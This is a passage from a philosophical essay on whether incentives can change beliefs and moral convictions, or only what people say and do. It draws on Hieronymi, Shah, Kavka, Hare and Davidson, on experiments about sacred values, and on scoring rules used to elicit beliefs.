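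Williams also argued that a state people could produce at will would lack the regular connection with their surroundings that perceptual beliefs need. That seems right about a creature that chose all its beliefs, but the Credamites rarely use their power and otherwise believe what they see. Williams appears to have identified something important in belief's aim at truth, but he did not show why that aim rules out believing at will.

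### Reasons to believe and reasons to want a belief

In *Believing at Will*, Hieronymi (2009) tries to complete the argument, starting by redescribing the Credamites. In her view, they voluntarily make themselves believe, as ordinary people do more slowly, rather than believing voluntarily. If a cook could produce soup just by deciding that there should be soup, the soup would still be the product of what she did and not itself an action. Hieronymi holds that a belief that someone acquires by trying is likewise a product of the attempt, however quick the attempt is.

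Hieronymi's argument depends on a distinction she had drawn in *Controlling Attitudes* between two kinds of reason. A constitutive reason for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, while an extrinsic reason shows only that the belief would be good to have. She imagines a witness whose life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent. The witness thinks the butler is guilty and is a terrible liar, so she has an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But when she finds that reason convincing, she comes to believe only that it would be good to think him innocent, and she still thinks he did it.

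On Hieronymi's account, believing something means having settled the question of whether it is true and being open to challenge on that question. Nobody can settle a question using considerations they think bear only on a different one. She compares the attempt to subtracting two by adding one. Her account also explains why, when the Credamites' trick fails and one of them has decided to believe something but does not yet believe it, it would be fair to ask why he wanted the belief but would make no sense to ask why he thought it was true.

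Extrinsic reasons can still lead people to do things that change their own beliefs. Someone kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm has an extrinsic reason to believe they are safe, namely that she wants to sleep. She can telephone them for that reason, but their answering the phone convinces her. Hieronymi calls this managerial control, and contrasts it with evaluative control, which people exercise when they change a belief by reconsidering what is true.

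This argument is better than Williams's because it does not depend on what people remember about their beliefs. Its conclusion is narrower than it may seem, since Hieronymi allows that a frightening enough threat might immediately cause someone to believe what the threatener demands, without any plan to bring the belief about. She denies only that this would be believing at will. Her argument supports the direct version of the separation claim, that nobody believes something simply because it is rewarded, if "because" refers to the person's own reason for thinking it true. If "because" refers only to a cause, the claim might be false of frightened or greedy people, and only observation could settle it.

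### From "should I believe it?" to "is it true?"

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, begins by observing that when someone asks herself whether to believe that it is snowing, she looks out of the window. Her question gives way to whether it is snowing, and nothing else seems relevant. Shah calls this transparency, and people can check for it in their own thinking. Imagining is different, since people do not decide whether to imagine snow by finding out whether there is any.

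Shah combines transparency with the principle that a consideration is a reason for someone to do or believe something only if it could move them when they deliberate about it. For example, it would be wonderful if a man jumped over the moon, but it makes no sense to tell him he has a reason to. Since only evidence can move people when they deliberate about what to believe, Shah concludes that only evidence can be a reason for belief. Philosophers call this view evidentialism. Its opponents, pragmatists, hold that the benefits of a belief can also be reasons for it.

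A pragmatist could accept transparency but treat it as merely a psychological obstacle. Shah finds this view in Richard Foley, who wrote that an offer of a million dollars might convince people that they had a good economic reason to believe that the earth is flat, but would not persuade them that it is flat. Shah replies that pragmatists cannot explain the obstacle. They cannot explain it by people's desire for true beliefs, because a husband whose wife is having an affair may want comfort more than truth, and he still can't settle whether to believe her faithful by considering how much better he would feel. They also cannot explain it by claiming that only evidence affects human beliefs, because wishful thinking affects them too. Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, so anyone who asks what to believe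 is already applying that standard.

The philosopher Stephanie Leary objects that even if truth is the standard for beliefs, it does not obviously follow that nothing else can be a reason for having one. A chess player may have a good reason to make a bad move, such as letting a child win. Shah could answer that the player can make the bad move for that reason, whereas nobody can conclude from the size of a fee that the earth is flat. That answer seems right as a description of conscious reasoning, and Foley would agree with it. Whether the fee should still count as a reason is partly a dispute about what "reason" means. Shah also accepts that wishes and fears can influence deliberation as long as the person does not acknowledge them, so his argument does not rule out a client's influence on an expert who sincerely considers only the evidence.

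### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Rewards can also have trouble producing intentions, which do not aim at truth. This suggests that belief's aim at truth is not the whole explanation of why rewards have trouble producing beliefs. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such a case. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay them a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. They need not drink the toxin, and are free to change their mind once they have the money.

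Most people would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, but by the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to it. The person can foresee that they will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If they plan to change their mind after midnight, they do not now intend to drink. The billionaire's terms exclude hypnosis and any arrangement that would give them a reason to drink, such as a contract to forfeit all their money if they don't. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want, because reasons for acting constrain intentions in the way that evidence constrains beliefs.

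Hieronymi draws the same parallel and explains why people seldom notice it. Suppose a boss cares only that an employee intends to finish a job by the end of the day. The employee can decide to finish it to please the boss, and so intend to. A reward for intending to do something is usually also a reason to do it, but the billionaire's offer is odd because it rewards the intention without giving a reason to act on it.

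By contrast, a reward for believing something is hardly ever evidence that it is true. Occasionally, though, the person can make it true. Richard Feldman pointed out that someone with a reason to believe that the lights are on in her office can go and switch them on. Similarly, the engineer could earn a bonus for believing that the bridge is safe by having it strengthened. Her change of belief would be legitimate because the bridge itself would have changed.

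### Rinard's case for practical reasons

Rinard defends the pragmatist side in *Equal Treatment for Belief*. She proposes that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" If people should do whatever has the best expected results, they should also believe whatever has the best expected results. On this view, evidence usually matters because true beliefs are usually useful, but it need not be decisive.

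In Rinard's main example, hundreds of miners are trapped in each of two mines. A billionaire will rescue each group only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even, and the evidence is neutral. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds, but Captain Bellwether fails and his miners die. Some philosophers say that each captain should try to believe it but should not believe it. Rinard objects that they must then fault Merriweather but not Bellwether, which is backwards. An evidentialist can reply that Merriweather deserves praise for what he did to save his miners, even if his belief about the stars was not well founded. Still, it is hard to say that he ought not to have believed it.

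The example assumes that Merriweather can form the belief, so it does not show that anyone could. Rinard argues for that separately. A driver who sees a police car slows down by pressing the brake. The brake is only her means of slowing, and her reason is to avoid a ticket. Now suppose someone will earn a billion dollars if she believes that the number of stars is even. She takes a pill that makes the evidence for this seem overwhelming, and she is convinced. Rinard says that the apparent evidence is only her means of believing, and that the money is her reason.

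Shah describes such pills differently. In his account, the person's reasoning about the money ends in an intention to swallow the pill, and the belief comes afterwards. The two accounts disagree about what to call the money but agree that the offer leads to an action, the action changes how the evidence looks, and belief follows. This is the indirect route, so the case does not refute the direct version.

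Rinard also thinks that people may sometimes believe directly for practical reasons. Someone may believe in God because it gives life meaning, or in a friend's innocence out of loyalty. Leary agrees that people can believe for practical reasons. These examples pose a greater challenge because they are common and involve no pill. But a loyal friend also tends to dwell on the evidence of innocence, or may have resolved to treat the friend as innocent, which is acceptance rather than belief. Rinard points out that people with a phobia of flying can be sure they will die while knowing that planes are very safe. This is good evidence that people can believe more than they think the evidence supports, but not that a reward can make them do so.

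### When the evidence is balanced

The modest view that Alston's example did not rule out has more recent defenders. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, argues that nothing prevents a person from believing at will in what he calls equipollent cases. He draws on permissivism, the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. If the evidence allows a person either to believe something or not to, she can do either without ignoring or misreading it, and the usual objections to believing at will seem not to apply.

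Cases where the evidence permits more than one conclusion are probably the best place to look for direct control over belief, but being permitted to hold either belief may not make someone able to choose between them. Two jurors may each recognize the other's verdict as reasonable without being able to adopt it. It also matters whether the choice concerns belief or credence. A person whose credence that a bridge is safe is 0.95 may be able to choose whether to treat the question as closed and get on with other work. It is much harder to see how she could choose to raise her credence to 0.99. If she can directly control only whether to close the question, a bonus might lead her to close it earlier than she otherwise would, without changing her estimate of the odds.

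Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, uses balanced cases to support the opposite side. Berker asks how practical reasons for belief, if there were any, would combine with other reasons to settle what a person should believe. A diner with equally good reasons to order either of two dishes may pick one, but a juror with equally good evidence for guilt and innocence seems bound to suspend judgment. If payment could be weighed together with evidence, a dollar for believing the defendant guilty should be enough to settle what the juror should believe. But a juror who concluded from the dollar that the defendant was guilty would seem to have misunderstood the question.

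William James defended something like the modest view in "The Will to Believe" (1896), against W. K. Clifford's claim that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence. James did not think people could believe anything they liked. Nobody, he wrote, can feel certain by effort of will that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars. He allowed such belief where the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is live (both options already have some appeal), forced (nobody can avoid it by waiting) and momentous. The Harvard notes suggest reading him as requiring both that the evidence does not settle the matter and that something important depends on believing.

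James was also interested in beliefs that help to make themselves true. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is 0.8 if she expects to recover and 0.3 if she does not. Whichever expectation she has, the odds support it, so evidence alone does not settle which to have, and her wish to live might reasonably do so. If optimism raised her chance only from 0.1 to 0.3, believing she will recover would still go against the evidence, although she would have good reason to want to believe it. Few incentives offered by other people resemble the first case, since an employer's bonus for believing that a bridge is safe, for example, does not make the bridge any stronger.

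### Pascal's advice

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that belief in God is the best bet even if God probably does not exist. If the probability is p, the reward for believers is infinite, and belief costs some finite amount c in this life, the expected value of believing is

p × ∞ − c

which is infinite for any p above zero. No human employer could match the offer, but it works no better than Alston's. As Shah observes, someone whom the wager convinces has learned that it would be in their interest to believe in God, and is no closer to thinking that God exists.

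Pascal saw the difficulty, so he told people who wanted faith to act as believers do, and predicted that belief would follow naturally. Shah describes several ways this might work. A religious community rewards people for acting like believers, and simple conditioning might in time produce the belief as well. Living among the devout might change how someone weighs the evidence, so that arguments they once thought weak come to seem good. Or, as James suggested, God may reveal himself only to people who approach him with some trust, in which case acting like believers would put them in a position to discover something true.

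Conditioning comes closest to a direct effect of reward on belief, because it works without new evidence, real or apparent. Shah accepts that practical considerations would then be responsible for the conversion, but denies that they would be the convert's reasons for believing. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether conduct shifts opinion in this way.

The Internet Encyclopedia reports a consensus that people have indirect control over at least some of their beliefs, for example by doing research, and Hieronymi writes that everyone agrees people can take steps to acquire or lose a belief. Evidentialists can accept this because these steps are actions, and nobody doubts that people act for rewards. Proast's penalties relied on the same fact, though Pascal's gambler applies the pressure to himself.

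The indirect route also has limits, which Williams explored through the example of a father whose son has almost certainly drowned. The father wants to believe that his son is alive, and a hypnotist could make him believe this. If he ultimately wants his son to be alive, the hypnotist cannot help him. If he only wants relief from misery, the plan makes sense, though Williams thought it deeply irrational. It may also be hard to carry out. The father would have to remove his other beliefs that imply the death, and then whatever supported them, a process that Williams suspected might never end.

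What an incentive can do this way therefore depends partly on how many other beliefs conflict with the new one. Someone who came to think that the United States is a British colony would have to revise their views about Congress, the dollar and most of the news. Almost nothing else Merriweather believes depends on whether the number of stars is even, so a hypnotist could change that belief and leave his others as they were. The engineer's opinion of her bridge is closer to Merriweather's case than to Alston's colony example. She could change it without giving up many other beliefs, and she already has some favorable load tests to reread.

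## Moral convictions and payment to act against them

So far the engineer's belief has been about whether a bridge will stand up, and such a belief does not by itself motivate her to do anything. But she may also believe it is wrong to sign off on a bridge she has doubts about. Many philosophers think a moral belief must motivate whoever has it, at least a little, to do what it requires. If she signs off on the bridge to get a bonus, an onlooker may suspect that she never really thought doing so was wrong, or that she no longer does.

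### What a conviction weighs

A theory named after David Hume gives the simplest account of how her conviction could survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Humeans hold that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire or some similar state. They often argue for this from "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so contrary facts count against it, but a desire is for the world to fit it, so it can reasonably persist when the world doesn't.

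On this view, a bonus works by giving the engineer something else to want. Refusing was worth −20 to her and signing −30. Suppose that her desire not to do wrong lowers the value of signing by another 25, to −55. She will then sign only for a bonus worth more than 35. If her employer offers 40, signing is worth −15 and she signs. She still thinks that the bridge has a 0.3 chance of being unsafe and that signing is wrong, and she minds doing wrong as much as before.

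Humeans point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to help relieve a famine, though only one of them writes a check. Their opponents, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, think a moral belief can motivate someone by itself, and reply that the two people may differ in other beliefs or have competing motives. Both views are compatible with the claim that incentives can change what agents do without changing what they sincerely believe. Even if the moral belief itself supplies the motivation, a large enough bonus could still outweigh it. The claim is threatened only if nothing can outweigh a sincere moral belief.

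### Hare on sincere assent

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare defended a view of that kind in *The Language of Morals* (1952). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument, which applies to the engineer as follows:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to refuse" is to guide conduct, so it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
2. That answer is a command to oneself, "Let me refuse", and not a statement of fact.
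3. Anyone who sincerely accepts a judgment must also accept what it entails.
4. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
5. So if the engineer could refuse and does not, she does not sincerely judge that she ought to refuse.

Hare thought it true by definition that "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to", if able, and not just that actions are good evidence of moral beliefs. On his view, an incentive that changed what the engineer did would therefore always change her moral judgment or show that she had never made it. At most, she had believed a principle that included a price, such as that one ought not to sign for less than 35.

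Hare had two explanations for people who seem to act against their principles. Some are psychologically unable to do otherwise, like Medea overcome by her passions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say they ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he later accepted, in a 1992 article, that different things go wrong in different cases, and that some may involve something like Plato's division of the soul into parts.

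Both explanations fit some people who take bribes. A clerk may be desperate for money, and a cynical official may call bribery "wrong" only because the training manual does. But it is hard to believe that everyone who calmly takes a bribe is either helpless or only pretending to disapprove. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert that had been cut into one portion per guest, and remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Many people probably take bribes in the same way. Hare also needed a way to distinguish people who can't resist from people who simply want the money more. Without one, he could explain away any counterexample by appealing to inability.

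### A false witness, threatened or paid

Immanuel Kant described a test case in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A prince wants to destroy an honorable man and orders someone to testify falsely against him or be executed immediately. Kant thought the person might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would have to admit that he could. Suppose he lies to save his life, and another witness tells the same lie for a week's wages.

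Each witness can ask whether lying is wrong, and also what he should do, all things considered. The threatened man may answer that the lie is a terrible wrong, but that he has most reason to stay alive. If he then lies, he acts against his moral judgment but follows his overall judgment. The prince changed only the overall judgment, by changing what the man stood to lose. The separation claim allows for this, just as it allows for a driver who decides not to speed after learning that fines have gone up. The separation claim for morals should therefore concern the judgment that an act is wrong.

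Even that judgment can change for good reason. If the prince had demanded a harmless lie about someone's age, the witness might conclude that telling it to save his life was not wrong at all. He would be recognizing that the threat had changed whether the lie was wrong. He could still think, as he always had, that such lies are wrong when nobody's life depends on them.

Hare's account of the threatened man is strained. It implies that he either was unable to refuse, which Kant denied, or did not sincerely think he ought to refuse. If the man spent the following years trying to clear the victim's name, it would be odd to tell him that he had not really believed it was wrong to lie.

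The witness who lies for a week's wages gives more reason to doubt his sincerity than the one who lies under threat of death. He could plainly have refused the money, and he would find it hard to argue that it made lying the best thing to do. He may have stopped thinking the lie was wrong, since bribes can shift moral as well as professional judgment, or he may never have thought it wrong. He may also think it wrong but care very little. On the Humean account, an incentive that works must have outweighed the conviction. Because a death threat could outweigh even a very strong conviction, giving in to one reveals almost nothing about the conviction's strength. Giving in to a smaller incentive, such as a week's wages, is better evidence that the conviction was weak or absent.

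He may also believe that he should refuse, all things considered, and take the money anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Davidson (1969), in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, recommended studying it in cases that don't involve morality, because the puzzle is how people can act against their overall judgment, moral or not. Two plausible principles together seem to rule it out. One is that people who judge one act better than another want more to do it. The other is that people do what they most want if they act intentionally and believe they are free to choose.

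Davidson kept both principles by distinguishing two judgments. The judgment that refusing is better in light of all the relevant considerations is relational, because it is about what those considerations support, while the judgment that refusing is simply better is unconditional. A detective can think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. In the same way, the witness can see that his reasons as a whole favor refusing without concluding that he should refuse. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the weak-willed person reaches the unconditional judgment from only some of the considerations. For the witness, these would be the money and what it would buy. This involves no contradiction, but Davidson thought it irrational, because a rational person does what he judges best on all the available reasons.

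On Davidson's account, then, the payment does change a judgment. The witness comes to judge that lying is simply better, though he still sees that his reasons as a whole are against it. Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, a depressed man who is well into a bottle of wine even though he needs to be up early the next day with a clear head. Sam tells a friend, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." There is no sign that he has failed to conclude that he should abstain. If someone like Sam is possible, as he seems to be, a witness can take the money while judging without qualification that he should refuse it. Alfred Mele suggests this might happen because rewards that seem close at hand, such as cash on the table, can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on them when they reflect.

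### Motivational internalism and the amoralist

Most philosophers who connect moral judgment with motivation now make a weaker claim than Hare's. Weak motivational internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it, though other desires can outweigh this motivation, and depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Michael Smith supports internalism by pointing out that people's motives reliably change when their moral opinions do. If someone who protests outside an abortion clinic is persuaded that abortion is permissible, people will expect her to stop protesting, even though nobody has paid her to.

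Weak internalism is compatible with the separation claim because it requires only that the engineer's conviction carry some weight against signing, and in the example it carries a weight of 25. Weak internalism does imply that someone who would lie for a penny, without any reluctance or regret, does not believe that lying is wrong.

Externalists, who think the connection between moral judgment and motivation is contingent, deny even that. Their main example is the amoralist, who makes moral judgments competently and sincerely but is wholly unmoved by them. According to Bromwich (2013), externalists usually cite psychopaths and people with depression as cases. Internalists often reply that amoralists use moral words only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. For example, a criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong" and mean only that other people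 call it wrong.

That reply works less well for someone who used to act on the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor. She decides she has done enough and no longer feels moved to go on, yet she still thinks she ought to. She has not become depressed, and she means the same thing by her words as before. Some internalists respond by requiring only that related judgments, such as her earlier ones, came with motivation. Under this weaker requirement, a long-serving official could also still believe that his work is wrong after the belief has stopped bothering him, provided it once did.

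The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that some people sincerely make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, reason about moral questions at a normal level but do not reliably act on their answers. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as evidence that their judgments don't motivate them. Critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only to report what others consider right, or may have some motivation after all. A missing skin response does seem weak evidence that someone has no motivation at all. But if Roskies is right, these patients' conduct can depart from their moral judgments even more easily than the engineer's, because they have no moral motivation for an incentive to outweigh.

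### If moral judgments are not beliefs

If a sincere moral judgment always motivates (internalism) and no belief motivates by itself (the Humean theory), then moral judgments are not beliefs. Expressivists accept this conclusion. They hold that to judge lying wrong is to have something like a desire or an attitude of disapproval toward it. If expressivists are right, the separation claim as worded does not apply to moral convictions, because they are not beliefs in the strict sense.

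It is easy to restate, though. Someone who hates cigarette smoke may work in a smoky bar for good wages without hating smoke any less. Expressivists should say the same about the engineer. The 25 is the weight of her disapproval of signing, and a bonus of 40 outweighs that disapproval without removing it. Expressivists should be more suspicious than externalists of people who call something wrong but feel no reluctance to do it, because on their view someone without such an attitude has made no moral judgment.

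Expressivists would also need to explain why nobody comes to disapprove of lying simply for a reward. They cannot use Williams's point that belief aims at truth, since on their view disapproval is not a belief. Hieronymi's distinction may still help, because a thousand dollars for disapproving of lying is a reason to want to disapprove, but it doesn't show that anything is objectionable about lying. The indirect route may be easier for attitudes than for ordinary beliefs, because people's likes and dislikes often change with habit and company, without any evidence.

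### Kant on conforming to duty

An incentive can also favor what a person already thinks is right. Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so in Kant's view his conduct has no moral worth. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant added that other people can force someone to do things that serve an end, but can never force anyone to adopt that end.

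Kant's distinction concerns the shopkeeper's motive rather than his beliefs. He may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong but never need to rely on that belief, because self-interest always gives him enough reason to charge a fair price. Customers cannot tell whether he has internalized honesty or merely complies with it until cheating becomes profitable. Even a shopkeeper who has always believed in honesty might then find that the belief influences him less than he had supposed.

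Kant admires duty as a motive, but Smith thinks that good people care directly about justice and about the welfare of those they love, and he calls caring only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice". A bonus for fair dealing can get merchants to charge fair prices, but merchants who do so for the bonus are not acting from duty or from concern for their customers.

### Offers that harden opposition

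The arithmetic so far has assumed that an offer does not change the weight of the conviction. Psychologists have tested this assumption on what they call sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. According to Scientific American, Philip Tetlock calls such exchanges "taboo trade-offs" because people react to them with moral outrage. In early laboratory studies, most of them on North American undergraduates, people often gave up their commitments fairly easily, and some psychologists concluded that these commitments were only "pseudosacred".

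*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on people with more at stake. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 54% of the students and 46% of the settlers. The absolutist settlers held that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel.

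Each participant responded to one of three randomly chosen versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one version for the students, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for a state of their own in the West Bank and Gaza. Another added $1,000 a year for ten years for every Palestinian family. A third replaced the money with a formal declaration that Israel was giving up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank. The settlers read about leaving 99% of the West Bank, and in their version with an added incentive, the United States would pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years.

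Among participants who opposed compromise but were not absolutists, the added incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal, as standard theory predicts. Among absolutists, it increased both in all three populations. In the engineer example, it is as if each unit added to the bonus added more than one unit to the 25 weighing against it.

Symbolic concessions reduced opposition. In deals where Israel gave up something it held sacred, the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger or disgust fell by nearly half. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deals would succeed, so the absolutists were apparently not just calculating that they were being offered a better deal.

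The study did not test whether absolutists can be paid to act against their convictions, because the deals were imaginary and the money mostly went to a government or a whole people. No participant could secretly accept a payment. Participants lose nothing by publicly rejecting a bribe to their nation in a survey, and doing so may be a way of showing loyalty. They also reported anger and support for violence, and their moral beliefs may have been the same before and after the offer. The results do rule out the assumption that a larger offer always brings people closer to agreeing.

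In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 American adults to choose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs. The statements ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". For each answer, participants could then name a price between $1 and $100, in real money, for signing the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. A dice roll set the offer, and those who had asked for less than the roll sold their answer for the amount rolled. On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal to sell.

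Six to fourteen months later, 28 participants answered the questions again, and 96.4% of the choices they had refused to sell were unchanged. Berns and colleagues also found that brain areas associated with retrieving rules were more active for statements people would not sell, and concluded that people treat sacred values as rules rather than weighing their costs and benefits. Pincus, LaViers and colleagues (2014), in *The Conforming Brain and Deontological Resolve*, repeated the auction with 77 people and again found mostly $1 prices and refusals, and more activity in one of the same brain areas. They also told participants how many earlier participants had agreed with them, and most people asked for more money to disown a popular answer than an unpopular one.

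These refusals cost people little, because Berns and colleagues paid each person the average over all the statements, so selling one answer for the full $100 added less than $2 to the total. Someone who would not deny God for $2 might do so for $10,000. The follow-up also doesn't show whether signing a false statement changes what people believe, because the stable answers were the ones people had not sold, and many of the others were about soft drinks and pets, where people might change their minds anyway.

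In a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran, who worked on the 2007 study, says he and his colleagues have also seen material offers backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Other work suggests that such findings have limits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that the two most direct brain studies of people willing to fight and die for sacred values, by Hamid and colleagues and by Pretus and colleagues, used participants chosen for their extreme views, who may not be like other people. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. The common ground also included recognition of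 Israel as a Jewish nation state. Ginges and colleagues' absolutist students had reacted angrily to a deal that included a similar recognition, and more angrily when it came with a billion dollars a year.

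## How to tell a changed statement from a changed belief

The researchers who asked settlers and students about imaginary peace deals had only their answers as evidence, and no money was at stake in those answers. Economists tend to distrust such answers and prefer to watch what people do when being wrong costs them money. That is often a better guide to belief, but choices are ambiguous in their own way, and payments meant to make people honest sometimes have other effects.

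### What bets leave open

The price someone will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a restaurant is open measures her credence that it is open only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether the restaurant is open or closed. That is a safe assumption for restaurants, but it may not be for the engineer and her bridge.

Suppose that her credence that the bridge is unsafe is 0.3, and that at first a dollar is worth the same to her either way. A bet that brings her x dollars if the bridge is unsafe and y dollars if it is safe (either can be a loss) is worth 0.3x + 0.7y. She will therefore pay up to $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge turns out to be unsafe. Her employer then announces that she will lose her job if it does. Without a salary she would need money badly, so a dollar is now worth three times as much to her in that outcome. Suppose the threat also leads her to dwell on the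 favorable load tests, and her credence that the bridge is unsafe falls to 0.125. The same bet is now worth

0.125 × 3x + 0.875 × y = 0.375x + 0.875y

This is 1.25 times its old value, whatever x and y are. She will accept and refuse the same bets as before and still pay up to $0.30 for the ticket, although her credence has fallen by more than half.

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the value of money depends on the state of the world. An onlooker can infer from bets only the product of an outcome's probability and the value of money in that outcome, and many different pairs give the same product. The mistake can also go the other way. The employer might give the engineer shares that would make her rich if the bridge was safe. A dollar might then be worth only half as much to her in that case, so she would pay up to about $0.46 for the ticket. An onlooker might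 think the shares had made her more pessimistic, when she was only buying insurance.

More bets of the same kind will not help. An investigator needs either to find out separately how much the bettor values money in each outcome, or to ask questions whose answers don't affect that value. For most people, whether unemployment rose ten years ago is such a question. Who will win the next election may not be, because the result could affect a person's job or taxes.

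### A payment rule that rewards honesty

When the value of money does not depend on the answer, a quadratic scoring rule gives people a reason to report their exact credence. The person states a number r. If the claim is true, she receives k(1 − (1 − r)²) dollars, and if it is false she receives k(1 − r²), where k sets the size of the payment. If her credence is p, her expected payment is

p × k(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × k(1 − r²) = k(1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

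Only the last term depends on what she says. It is zero when r equals p and reduces her payment otherwise, so she expects to earn most by telling the truth. A report off by 0.1 costs her 0.01k on average, and one off by 0.2 costs her 0.04k.

Now suppose that she also gains from stating a higher number, perhaps because her employer likes to hear that the bridge is safe. If this benefit is b times r, raising her report slightly brings her b and costs her 2k(r − p) for each unit of increase. The two balance when

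r = p + b/(2k)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If it is above 1, she should report 1. The exaggeration b/(2k) shrinks as k grows, but a larger k does nothing to correct p itself.

The table compares two engineers. One has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is safe and wants to please her employer (b = 0.4). The other no longer cares about pleasing anyone, but an earlier bonus has raised his credence to 0.9.

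| Payment scale k | Report of the engineer who exaggerates | Report of the engineer whose belief has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

At the lowest payment, nobody could tell the engineers apart. If an investigator sees the first engineer's reports at two payment levels, the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 implies that b is 0.4 and that her current credence is 0.7. To find out whether the employer's reward had already changed her belief, the investigator would have to compare her with similar engineers who never had the reward.

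The method also assumes that the payment for accuracy does not change p. But someone who can earn more from a right answer may think again, and her report may then change because her belief has changed. This possibility is the main reason the experiments on political beliefs are hard to interpret.

### When the payment distorts the answer

The derivation also assumes that people try to maximize their average earnings. Many would rather have a smaller but safer sum, and under a quadratic rule they can get it by moving their report toward 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever the outcome. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

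Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on questions where they knew what an honest answer would be. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gave a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 changed these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. A student could therefore raise the chance of winning with a blue urn by 15 percentage points while lowering the overall chance by only one.

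When students could see the chances of winning attached to each report, 41.5% of their reports were false, and these tended to be too close to 0.5. Among students who heard only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning, 21.7% of reports were false. A third group saw the chances and had a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning, and 32.5% of their reports were false. In another group, which learned the payoffs gradually from feedback, the rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

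The distortion was large enough to change the conclusion when Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the detailed payoffs, men were more confident of their ranking than women, as in the original study, and this helped to explain the difference in entry. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the payoffs. The experiments tested the binarized rule, so they do not show how often people misreport under the cash version, but small lies reduce expected earnings very little under that version too. Paying people for accuracy can make their reports less accurate, and an investigator who did not know the true probabilities could mistake the resulting caution for real doubt.

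### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists have used simpler accuracy payments to study why American Democrats and Republicans often disagree in surveys about matters of fact, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. The two groups may really believe different things, or some people may be giving the answer that makes their party look good. Researchers call it expressive responding when people give answers that are more partisan than their underlying perceptions. The pleasure of cheering for a party is not strictly an incentive, because it can exist without anyone attaching it to the answer to influence people, but it works like b in the formula. The approval of fellow partisans is closer to a true incentive.

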